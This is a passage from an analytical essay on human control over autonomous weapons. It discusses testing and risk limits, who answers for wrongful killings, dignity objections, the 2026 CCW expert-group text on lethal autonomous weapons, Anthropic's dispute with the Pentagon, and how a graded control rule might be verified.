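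The more informative figures mentioned earlier, such as Maven's 60 per cent accuracy in identifying objects, measure the performance of software that advises people. None of these sources gives the rate at which weapons that choose their own targets attack civilians by mistake, which is the figure a commander would most want.

In the United States, outsiders now have less information about weapons testing. Congress created the Pentagon's independent test office in 1983, after scandals over badly tested weapons. The office's public annual reports described problems with a wide range of major weapons. By 31 July 2026, all its unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, according to an August letter to the defence secretary from Senator Warren's office (2026). The law requires an unclassified version of the annual report. The Pentagon says that cutting the office will save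 money (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

The office also has fewer people to oversee testing. The letter says that its authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and the programmes it oversees from 265 to 173. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that staff each had more programmes than before, some in fields they didn't know, and that they said this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. That audit covers weapons in general, but another congressional report found that the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects don't always closely follow its AI guidelines, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

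Armies may have much better data that they keep secret, and they have good reasons not to tell an enemy what fools their weapons. But outsiders have little reason to trust a risk score they can't check, and under the rule for weak evidence in Blanchard and colleagues' matrix, they should assume a higher risk.

### Limits or monitoring

Testing can readily support some claims about risk. An army can show that a weapon's error rate was below a certain level under stated conditions. It can also compare two versions of a weapon. If both versions of the tank-hunting munition examined the same 3,000 civilian vehicles, version 1 would make about 6 mistakes and version 2 about 18, a gap that chance would rarely produce. But testing can't show that a weapon will attack civilians less than once in 10,000 encounters in a future war against an enemy who is trying to fool it.

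Engineers can also cap the harm a weapon can do without estimating any probability. Blanchard and colleagues point out that a system's hardware and software limit what it can do, even if its behavior within those limits is unpredictable. Ten munitions with one warhead each can make at most ten mistaken strikes. If they carry fuel for twenty minutes, they can't reach a city two hours away. A geofence is a weaker guarantee, because an enemy may be able to interfere with the navigation it relies on.

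People who favour monitoring can object that a ceiling set without knowing the risk may be wrong. It might keep a safe weapon away from a front where it would save soldiers' lives, and only experience will show that. This is true, but an army that relies on monitoring learns from mistakes after people have died from them. Suppose an army withdraws a munition after three confirmed attacks on civilians, and its investigators manage to confirm one such attack in four. On average, the munition will have attacked civilians 12 times by then, and if the failures are linked, all 12 attacks could happen in the same minute.

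Deep uncertainty about the risk is therefore a reason to set fixed limits first, at least on how many munitions an army launches at once, how far they can go and how long they can fly. The results of monitoring should then determine whether the limits change. One suspicious strike is reason enough to tighten a limit, but loosening one should require a long run of trials in varied conditions, with renewed testing after each update.

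This argument supports a limit on harm, not a minimum level of human control. Requiring a person to approve each attack would help with linked failures because it would slow the munitions down, even if the operator approved everything. Someone might then notice the first burning lorry before the hundredth attack. An automatic cap on the number of attacks per hour would have the same effect without an operator.

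## Whether control protects anything besides safety

Suppose an army has to retake a town where 10,000 civilians still live. If it sends soldiers, it expects them to kill 10 civilians in attacks that break the law of war. It could instead send drones that find and attack enemy fighters with nobody approving or supervising the attacks. Suppose also that testers have somehow solved every measurement problem and shown that the drones would kill only 2 civilians in such unlawful attacks.

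The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines could follow the law of war better than soldiers do. As Amoroso and Tamburrini describe his view, soldiers often break the law out of fear, anger, frustration or self-preservation, none of which affect robots. If autonomous drones did follow the law better, anyone who wants human control purely for safety should choose them over soldiers. If sending the drones would still be wrong, then human control protects something besides safety.

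In *Robots and Respect* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow rejects soldiers' record as the standard. He points out that a soldier who carelessly kills two civilians for every ten fighters can't excuse it by saying that others kill three. That shows that 2 deaths can be wrong even when 10 would be worse, but it gives the army no reason to choose the 10. Sparrow also argues that civilians who said they preferred the drones would not be consenting, because the army would be threatening them with something worse. This is fair, but their preference is still good evidence of which option is better for them.

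### Who answers for the deaths

Sparrow had earlier made a different argument, about responsibility. *Killer Robots* (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. It hasn't mistaken them for anyone else. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A person who did this would face trial for a war crime, but Sparrow finds nobody to put on trial here:

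- The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people. They also can't predict or control what it does once it has learned from experience.
- The commander accepted a risk by launching it, much as an artillery officer accepts that shells may land off target. But the more the aircraft really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the commander for its choices.
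- The aircraft can't suffer, so nobody can punish it. If engineers built one that could suffer as people do, it would matter morally as much as a soldier, and sending it to war in a soldier's place would defeat the purpose.

Sparrow thinks this responsibility gap makes such weapons wrong to use, because an army owes even its enemies someone who will answer for killing them, and owes their relatives an explanation. Killing people without this accountability, Sparrow argues, treats them "like vermin". Sparrow compares the aircraft to child soldiers, who make choices their commanders don't fully control but are too young to take the blame.

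Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, and nobody doubts that Kony is responsible for the people they killed, because he gave them weapons they lacked the competence to use properly. Simpson and Müller argue that a commander who launches an autonomous aircraft that might massacre prisoners is responsible in the same way.

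That is convincing when the commander could have foreseen the crime. Simpson and Müller compare a weapon to a bridge to explain failures that nobody could reasonably have prevented. If a bridge marked for 5 tons collapses under a 7-ton truck, the driver is to blame, and if it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame. But if a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years destroys a bridge that was properly designed, built and used, nobody is to blame.

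Simpson and Müller would divide responsibility for the drones similarly. Public authorities would have to set a standard of reliability, engineers to meet it, and commanders to keep to the approved uses. Some wrongful deaths would still be nobody's fault. Simpson and Müller accept this if the drones put the other side's civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and if that risk is as low as technology allows. The drones over the town meet the first condition. They would fail the second if adding a supervisor could cut the expected deaths from 2 to 1, so the army might still need a supervisor, but only to make the drones safer.

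Simpson and Müller also say that armies must be able to justify a risk to each person who bears it, so lowering the total number of expected deaths isn't enough. Suppose 100 of the town's civilians use crutches, which the drones sometimes mistake for rifles, and both deaths expected with drones are among them. With soldiers, everyone in town faces a risk of 1 in 1,000. With drones, the risk to people on crutches rises to 1 in 50, and they would have good reason to object. Human Rights Watch warns that developers' biases and choice of training data could make autonomous weapons discriminate in ways like this.

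Sparrow conceded in 2016 that the responsibility gap probably depends on a demanding idea of autonomy, and that some planned weapons may have no agency at all. A drone that matches camera images to a stored description of a fighter is much more like a faulty bridge than a child soldier, who has some agency.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask what kind of control would prevent a responsibility gap. They start from a theory by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derive two conditions for a weapon to be under meaningful human control:

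- Tracking means that the weapon responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. If the reasons or facts were different, it would behave differently.
- Tracing means that at least one person who helped design or use the weapon understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

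They illustrate tracking with a program trained to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well only because most of the wolves were standing in snow. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

The drones over the town could have the same flaw. Suppose they attack anyone who moves outdoors at night, and kill few civilians because most people obey a curfew. They are tracking who is outdoors rather than who is a fighter, so if a fire drove families into the street, the drones would attack them. The tracking condition would rule these drones out despite their excellent record. But the reason for ruling them out is still safety, since they would kill civilians if circumstances changed.

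Tracing protects responsibility as well as safety. Suppose the programmers know about the curfew problem but assume the commander will deal with it. The commander accepts responsibility for the drones but believes they can recognise fighters. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that one person must both understand what the drones can do and accept responsibility for them. Otherwise there is a responsibility gap, even if nobody meant any harm. Proper training for the commander would close it.

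Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack. The drones could be under meaningful human control if they could tell fighters from civilians and recognise a surrender, and if the commander who launched them knew their limits and expected to answer for the result. In 2018 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubted that weapons could yet make these distinctions on a disorderly battlefield, or that commanders would understand them well enough, but they left the possibility open. Article 36 would rule it out because the organisation wants human control over individual attacks.

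Control in this sense doesn't make a weapon safe or lawful. A commander might knowingly use an indiscriminate weapon to carry out an unlawful attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say this weapon meets both conditions, because it does what its commander wants and the commander is plainly guilty.

### Commanders, states and scapegoats

An army could try to close the gap by naming someone responsible. Davidovic thinks even an arbitrary assignment of responsibility could work if it is clear. That is plausible for compensation but not for punishment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and a real opportunity to act. Punishing someone without these would be unfair, and courts might refuse to do it.

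Suppose the army tells a lieutenant to watch 50 drones, with a button to stop any of them. A warning appears on one screen, and four seconds later that drone attacks a family. An inquiry finds that the lieutenant failed to press the button. This is the injustice Sparrow feared in 2007, that an officer would be blamed for something the officer could not control. Blaming the lieutenant also protects the general who decided that one person could watch 50 drones. Adding the lieutenant gave the army someone to punish without giving anyone more control, because by Douer and Meyer's measure, an operator who almost never changes the outcome has almost no share in it.

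It makes more sense to blame people for decisions they had time to think about. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, from the American technology think tank IEET, notes that the law has long dealt with people who direct others to do harm. A commander who sends out drones knowing that they can't recognise a surrender could be held responsible for that recklessness, even though nobody controlled the individual attacks. Because a commander can be to blame for giving up control, Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a statement to the UN expert group, goes too far in saying that meaningful responsibility is possible only under meaningful human control. The claim is closer to the truth when everyone was careful and the weapon did something nobody expected.

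States can answer for such cases too. Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and liable to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. A soldier launched the drones, so the state can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software. The families might then get money and an explanation, which is part of what Sparrow says relatives are owed, but they would not see anyone punished.

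Even when people make the decisions, families do not reliably get an explanation. A ground commander ordered the 2019 strike that hit three farm workers in Syria, and the US military still rejected the survivor's claim. The worry about responsibility is therefore a good reason to require trained commanders, records of each attack and an outside investigation. It is a weaker reason to require a person to control every attack, because an army can have a person in control and still hold nobody to account.

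### The dignity argument

Autonomous drones probably killed people for the first time about two years ago. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine. A Ukrainian drone maker said that AI identified the targets: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." If everyone in the field was an enemy soldier still able to fight, someone worried only about civilians would have little to object to. It is also clear who launched the drones. But people who object on grounds of dignity think the attack may still have wronged the soldiers it killed.

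The philosopher Peter Asaro, whom Leonard Kahn (2022) quotes, says "we cannot accept" an automated system deciding to take a human life. Asaro separates the question of whether a machine could make such decisions well from whether it should make them at all. He compares this to courts, where defendants would lose the right to have a human being consider their case even if a program convicted fewer innocent people than judges do.

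Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that human dignity requires that a person make the decision to end a life. But according to *Autonomous weapon systems: a threat to human dignity?* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog, Heyns used the phrase "affront to human dignity" about law enforcement. A right to individual consideration fits policing much better than war, because a police officer has to judge whether a particular person is about to kill someone, while a soldier may generally attack enemy combatants for being combatants.

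Human Rights Watch's version applies to both. It argues that machines cannot understand the value of a human life, and that their algorithms reduce people to data points. The ICRC adds that handing such decisions to machines diminishes the moral agency of the people who use the weapon. *Crimes of dispassion*, an article on systematic killing, argues that these weapons dehumanise their users as well as their targets, and that official approval and routine worsen this by wearing down moral restraint. If so, armies with autonomous weapons may come to kill more readily, and the 2 deaths in the town would underestimate the long-term harm.

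### Whether a shell shows any more respect

An artillery shell doesn't understand the value of life either, and the crew who fire it at a trench may know nothing about the people inside. Amanda Sharkey's *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018) names Birnbacher and Pop among the critics of relying on dignity to oppose autonomous weapons.

Sparrow takes the objection about older weapons seriously. *Robots and Respect* starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that people must treat even an enemy as a person, so a hostile act must be aimed at someone and not just at a situation. When an autonomous weapon picks a target, nobody seems to have this relationship with the victim. But Sparrow admits that the weapon may just be a tool of the officer who launches it. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away doesn't know whom it will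 kill, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. If those ways of killing are compatible with respect, it is hard to see why killing with an autonomous weapon is not.

Sparrow then falls back on social convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses, even though the dead person feels no pain, and shared customs partly determine what counts as mutilation. A survey found strong public hostility to letting robots kill. Sparrow takes this to mean that most people think letting robots kill is deeply disrespectful, and concludes that states have enough reason to ban autonomous weapons. Sparrow concedes that a case based on convention is much weaker than opponents might like.

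The survey only weakly supports that conclusion. People may dislike autonomous weapons because they expect them to make mistakes, in which case many of them might accept drones that killed 2 civilians instead of 10. Researchers could test this by telling respondents that the weapons make fewer mistakes and asking again. Conventions also change, and after twenty years of autonomous weapons the public might no longer find them shocking.

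If the army sends soldiers to the town instead of drones, it respects the fighters' dignity by having a person make each decision to kill, but 8 more civilians die. Defenders of the dignity argument can reply that a real army would have other choices, such as better-trained soldiers or drones that need a person's approval. But if the army can only choose between the soldiers and the drones, they have to accept the 8 extra deaths or admit that dignity doesn't always come first.

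### Banning weapons aimed at people

The ICRC gives both kinds of reason for banning autonomous weapons that target people. Its then president, Peter Maurer, based the proposal on ethics and on the need to protect civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, published on the organisation's blog on 3 December 2026, called the ban an urgent need. In an August guest post, *The machines must not choose who dies*, Owuamanam (2026) added a concern about fairness, that automated force will fall hardest on the people least able to build such weapons or resist them.

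Some existing bans protect soldiers from particular weapons even though an enemy may lawfully kill those soldiers, so a ban doesn't have to rest on danger to civilians. The ICRC cites the 1868 St Petersburg Declaration on exploding bullets and the later ban on blinding lasers. But these weapons cause especially cruel injuries, whereas a missile does the same damage whether a drone or a pilot fires it. Sparrow replies that the officer's weapon is the whole autonomous system, not just the missile, and that using such a system can be wrong in itself. This reply is coherent, but it depends on the disputed claim that killing this way is disrespectful.

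It is also hard to see why dignity would protect an infantryman but not the crew of a tank. A munition that finds tanks by their engine heat kills the people inside without anyone considering them as individuals. Yet the ICRC would allow autonomous attacks on tanks, with restrictions. Risk explains that distinction better than dignity does, because a tank is nearly always a lawful target, while a person may be a civilian or may be surrendering. Amoroso and Tamburrini are more consistent, since they treat crewed vehicles like people. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) supports the ban but stresses that a ban would not address all the other concerns about autonomous weapons.

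A state's reason for wanting human control determines what it should do as machines improve. If its only reason was safety, it should stop requiring supervision once weapons reliably do less harm unsupervised. A state concerned about responsibility could also let the drones into the town if a commander understood them and would answer for launching them. A state that objects on grounds of dignity should keep them out even if they would kill no civilians.

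People who think it is wrong in itself for a machine to decide to kill someone can't accept a formula like Blanchard and colleagues', in which a great enough military need can outweigh any harm. Opponents of torture likewise can't accept a formula that permits it when the score is high enough. States that want a ban on autonomous weapons for safety and states that want one to protect human dignity can support the same ban today. But if trials showed that the machines had become better than soldiers, the first group might insist on reviewing the ban, and the second would have no reason to agree.

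## What states have agreed, and whether it sets a threshold

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to write a text on lethal autonomous weapons, and adopted it by consensus. The official date of adoption is 4 September 2026, but the chair had stopped the clock, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the session ended in the early hours of 5 September.

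The text is a "set of elements of an instrument", meaning parts that a treaty or weaker document might contain. It isn't legally binding, but the United States, Russia and China all joined the consensus, so it is a good guide to how far governments agree about human control.

### Which weapons the text covers

Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and other components that together can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to a United Nations transcript from 4 September, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, stated the group's understanding that this description depends on what a system is capable of doing. The group had considered basing it on a weapon's purpose or primary function, but did not adopt the idea.

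A munition that can attack on its own therefore probably fits the description even if an army promises to keep an operator in charge. Phalanx may fit it too, since a gun built to shoot down missiles could also hit a crewed aircraft.

The description excludes weapons that attack a specific group of targets chosen by the people carrying out the attack, for example missiles that divide a chosen line of tanks among themselves. It covers weapons that select which objects to attack when people have chosen only a category of target, for example a sensor-fused round that searches a field for anything resembling a tank. Amoroso and Tamburrini draw nearly the same line.

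In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari says he thinks the description is unclear about which components belong to a weapon. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. That would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The adopted text requires only that components be "operating together". In a military network, one sensor may spot a vehicle, a program elsewhere may identify it, and the closest weapon may attack it. These roles can change from one attack to the next, so nobody may be able to say beforehand which equipment reviewers should assess as the autonomous weapon.

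### What it forbids and requires

The prohibitions appear to follow existing law, so the threshold they set is one that every weapon already has to meet. In its August comments on the July draft, the ICRC singled out a ban on using these weapons where their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. According to Human Rights Watch, the final text still restricts systems that cannot comply with that law.

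The ICRC had also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. The July draft contained neither, although the GGE on LAWS had included the rule limiting targets in its December 2025 draft.

The duty of human control is newer. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held a week after the group adopted the text, records in den Bosch describing the duty as a requirement of control and human judgement "to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict". On that description, control is a means of complying with the law. A weapon used with no human control would fail the requirement. But if an army could show that it used a weapon lawfully with very little human involvement, it could argue that this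 was enough.

That is a poor result for Article 36, which wants people to keep control regardless of the risk. The group also removed a reference to ethical considerations, which might have supported a duty of control that didn't depend on compliance. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes an earlier draft, from November 2024, that was closer to Article 36's position. It would have prohibited systems operating without context-appropriate control and judgement, making human control a threshold condition in its own right, though states would still have had to agree on how much control was appropriate.

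Panama had called the draft paragraphs on control "the heart of our discussion", according to another United Nations transcript. Panama later regretted that the report lacked practical guidance on how to apply control and judgement. The United States praised the paragraphs explaining the two concepts as a critical advance.

### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

The group's drafts used "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead of "meaningful human control". The new phrase seems to mix the two sides' language. "Control" is the campaigners' word, while "judgement" and "appropriate" appear in the Pentagon's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment".

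Campaigners gained a commitment to control, a word that the American phrase avoids, but lost "meaningful", which Article 36 used to mark a minimum that states had yet to define. States that wanted flexibility gained explicit recognition that the amount of control can vary. Supporters of graded control seem to have gained most, but the agreed wording, unlike Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal, doesn't specify which circumstances call for which level of control.

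The chair, In den Bosch, tried to get states to fill the gap. His questions included which facts about the context should determine how much control is necessary and when, and whether people could exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). In September 2025, delegates were still debating what the term meant (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*).

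By September 2026, they had settled at least one of these questions. Italy told the preparatory meeting that people could exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". This wording would count a planner's decisions as control, as the Dutch government has argued, and could also count an engineer's decision to limit a munition's flight to twenty minutes. But if any earlier decision is enough, the requirement excludes almost nothing, which was Article 36's complaint about the British minister's promise in 2013.

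It was also unclear whether the phrase created a new duty. In January 2026, the chair moved it from the duties that restate existing law to those specific to autonomous weapons (Acheson 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*). The move made the phrase look more like a new rule.

After the text was adopted, the chair and the American delegate both spoke of "control and human judgment", leaving out "context-appropriate". In that word order, "human" describes only the judgement, so a state might argue that an automatic cut-off or a geofence provides the control. France and Human Rights Watch both took the text to mean human control.

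### Predictability and risk

The biggest late change was to the rules on how well people must be able to predict a weapon. The July draft required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In the 3 September transcript, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair, In den Bosch, acknowledged that some delegations didn't accept certain terms in that paragraph as agreed terms of humanitarian law. Many others considered the paragraph very important, and he tried to keep it by clarifying the terms.

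The compromise failed, and the final version dropped all four requirements. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. In the chair's summary, the remaining requirement is that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

Stop Killer Robots had argued that an adequate understanding of a weapon's effects depends on the qualities that states removed. This is largely right, so the duty to understand a weapon may still include some duty to predict what it will do. But a manufacturer that doesn't want to publish an error rate can now point out that states considered requiring reliability and then dropped the requirement.

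People who favour risk management got some of what they wanted. The elements include measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, from a list the chair called broad. This builds on one of the eleven guiding principles that CCW members endorsed in 2019, under which risk assessments and mitigation measures should be part of designing, developing, testing and deploying new weapons technology. The principle requires a process but doesn't set a risk tolerance. An army could assess the munition, find that it would hit 12 civilian vehicles in a town, add a geofence that leaves 11 of them in danger, and still say it had followed the principle.

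India said that the 2026 elements make the guiding principles more concrete. But the elements are narrower in one respect, because the final version removed references to design and development. Many of the best opportunities to reduce risk come at those stages, when engineers choose the training data and decide how long the weapon can fly.

The group also did not settle what should happen when engineers change a weapon after its review. The chair's draft of 3 September had used the word "material" for the kind of change that mattered, because "substantially" was too ambiguous. France later listed legal reviews of modified systems among the subjects missing from the report, along with the technical details of testing. The United States, whose own rules already require new tests after some changes, said the group needed more time to decide when and how to review modifications. Until the group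 decides, the elements do not answer the objection that a certificate either prevents changes to a weapon or goes out of date.

### The readings that states put on record

Turkey did the most to limit what the text could mean. On the day of adoption, its delegate said the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" beyond humanitarian law. Turkey, which isn't a party to Additional Protocol I, added that the word "must" in the text holds each state only to its existing obligations. It also rejected any reading of the text that would require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

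Supporters of meaningful human control could accept that last point, since Roff and Moyes asked for human judgement about each attack, not constant control. The claim about legal standards is more damaging to their position. If Turkey is right, a weapon that satisfied the law before September still satisfies it, and the elements only describe the existing threshold in more detail.

Russia accepts that human control is important for obeying humanitarian law, but wants each state to decide the forms and methods of that control. It told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could make war less harmful. Under this approach, an army could use as much or as little human control as it liked, with no outside check on whether that was enough.

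The United States has also argued that existing law is sufficient. In September it asked for more work on how that law applies to these weapons and what states should do to comply. It suggested subgroups on particular legal and technical issues, more meetings each year, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. These steps could help states work out what control requires in practice, but they would also postpone a treaty.

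China said much less. It welcomed the report, supported continuing to develop rules under the convention, and hoped for a mutually acceptable mandate. None of this commits it to a particular level of control.

Austria, which wants a treaty, complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still accepted the text as a basis for negotiations. Its delegate warned that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not resolve the questions the experts had left open.

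### Anthropic's refusal

A dispute within the United States raised the question of whether limits on autonomous weapons are about safety or principle. In February 2026, the Pentagon wanted the AI company Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its Claude models. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

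Anthropic's main stated reason for the weapons exception was reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and would put American troops and civilians at risk. He also thought such weapons might prove critical for national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable. He would have had little reason to make that offer if he believed that machines should never decide to kill.

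The objection to mass surveillance was different. Amodei called it incompatible with democratic values, and better models would not remove that problem.

Amodei added that fully autonomous weapons could not be relied on to show the judgement of trained soldiers without proper oversight, and that the necessary safeguards did not yet exist. This is closer to the case for human control, but it still concerns what the technology and its safeguards can do at present. Anthropic had in effect set a threshold based on risk, because it ruled out a whole category of use for now but left open that it might allow it later.

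### What the Review Conference decided

Support for a treaty grew in the year before the November conference. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (Automated Decision Research, 2026) reports that in September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating. Of these, 70 were among the CCW's 128 parties, or about 55 per cent. The CCW decides by consensus, so this majority could not start negotiations.

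In October, the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the conference committee on autonomous weapons, proposed 15 days of negotiations in both 2027 and 2028, ending with a draft protocol. Seven countries from different regions had wanted 25 days and a draft in 2027, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots raised its count of supporting states to 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

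Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, called the result a minimal consensus. JURIST reported that the United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The experts will instead keep drafting until 2028 and recommend whether their text should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

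Two more years of drafting could still be useful. The experts could decide which circumstances require an operator's approval, or when a modified weapon needs another review, before anyone knows whether the text will be binding. States may speak more freely while it has no legal force. But agreement on those details would not remove the main obstacle, because the states that blocked negotiations in November could also block a binding text in 2028.

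Governments that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as they did for anti-personnel landmines. Russia says moving the discussion would be counterproductive, and even South Africa, which wanted a mandate to negotiate, warned against leaving the CCW. A separate treaty could set a stricter minimum of control, but it would not bind the states that stayed out, which might include those with the most advanced autonomous weapons.

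### Whether anyone could verify a graded rule

If states make the amount of control depend on the circumstances, they will need a way to tell whether others are complying, and "context-appropriate" gives them very little to check. An army could send the launcher-hunting munition over a town for six hours and say its planners considered this appropriate. Without an agreed list of circumstances and limits, an outsider would struggle to prove them wrong.

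The problem is the planners' discretion, not that the rule is graded. Lorry drivers in the European Union generally have to take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours at the wheel. The rest they need depends on how long they have driven, which a device in the cab records, so an inspector doesn't have to judge whether a driver was tired.

States could write a similar rule for loitering munitions. The limits below are invented, but they show what it might look like:

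| Where the munition operates | Longest time without contact | Human role in each attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sea area closed to civilian boats | 20 minutes | None after launch |
| Open country with few civilians | None | A supervisor can stop it |
| Town | None | An operator must approve it |

The munition or its control station would record its position, the time of launch, any loss of contact and every approval. Inspectors could compare these records with the table. Fifty approvals in 100 seconds would strongly suggest that nobody had looked at the video properly, though inspectors could not tell whether an operator had understood it.

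Armies would not want to show an enemy their records during a war, and they might not have to. A computer can turn a record into a short code, called a hash, that will no longer match if anyone alters the record. The army could give the code to a neutral body after each mission and keep the record itself secret. If someone later disputed an attack, the army would have to produce the record, which the neutral body would check against the code. Turkey insisted in September that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data, and this scheme would need neither.

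Inspectors could also check a random sample of mission records after a war. If 1 mission in 20 had broken the limits, checking 60 records would give them about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation.

That figure depends on the records being complete and true. An army could leave out its worst missions, or record a false position before the computer produced the code. Wreckage with no matching record might expose a missing mission, but only if somebody found it and could work out who had launched the weapon. States would also disagree about what counts as a town, and a map agreed before the war would not show that 3,000 refugees had since moved into a few farm buildings.

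Inspections before a war would reveal less. An inspector might confirm that a munition has a radio link and that its software prompts an operator for approval, but the army could install different software the next day. The chair's reading of paragraph 25 helps a little, because if the description depends on what a system can do, it covers a munition that can attack alone even if its owner says it will always use an operator.

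A single minimum for every weapon would have most of the same difficulties, because compliance would still depend on what happened during each mission. A graded rule would also cause disputes about which level applies, so states that want to verify it should use few levels and define them by facts a machine can record. Such a rule would sometimes be too strict. For example, it might make a munition return after 20 minutes over an empty sea when 25 would have been just as safe.

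It would also need inspectors, which the major military powers have shown little sign of accepting. In September, the United States offered voluntary exchanges on how states comply with humanitarian law, and India wanted a forum to discuss how they apply the agreed elements, but neither proposal would let one state check another's records.
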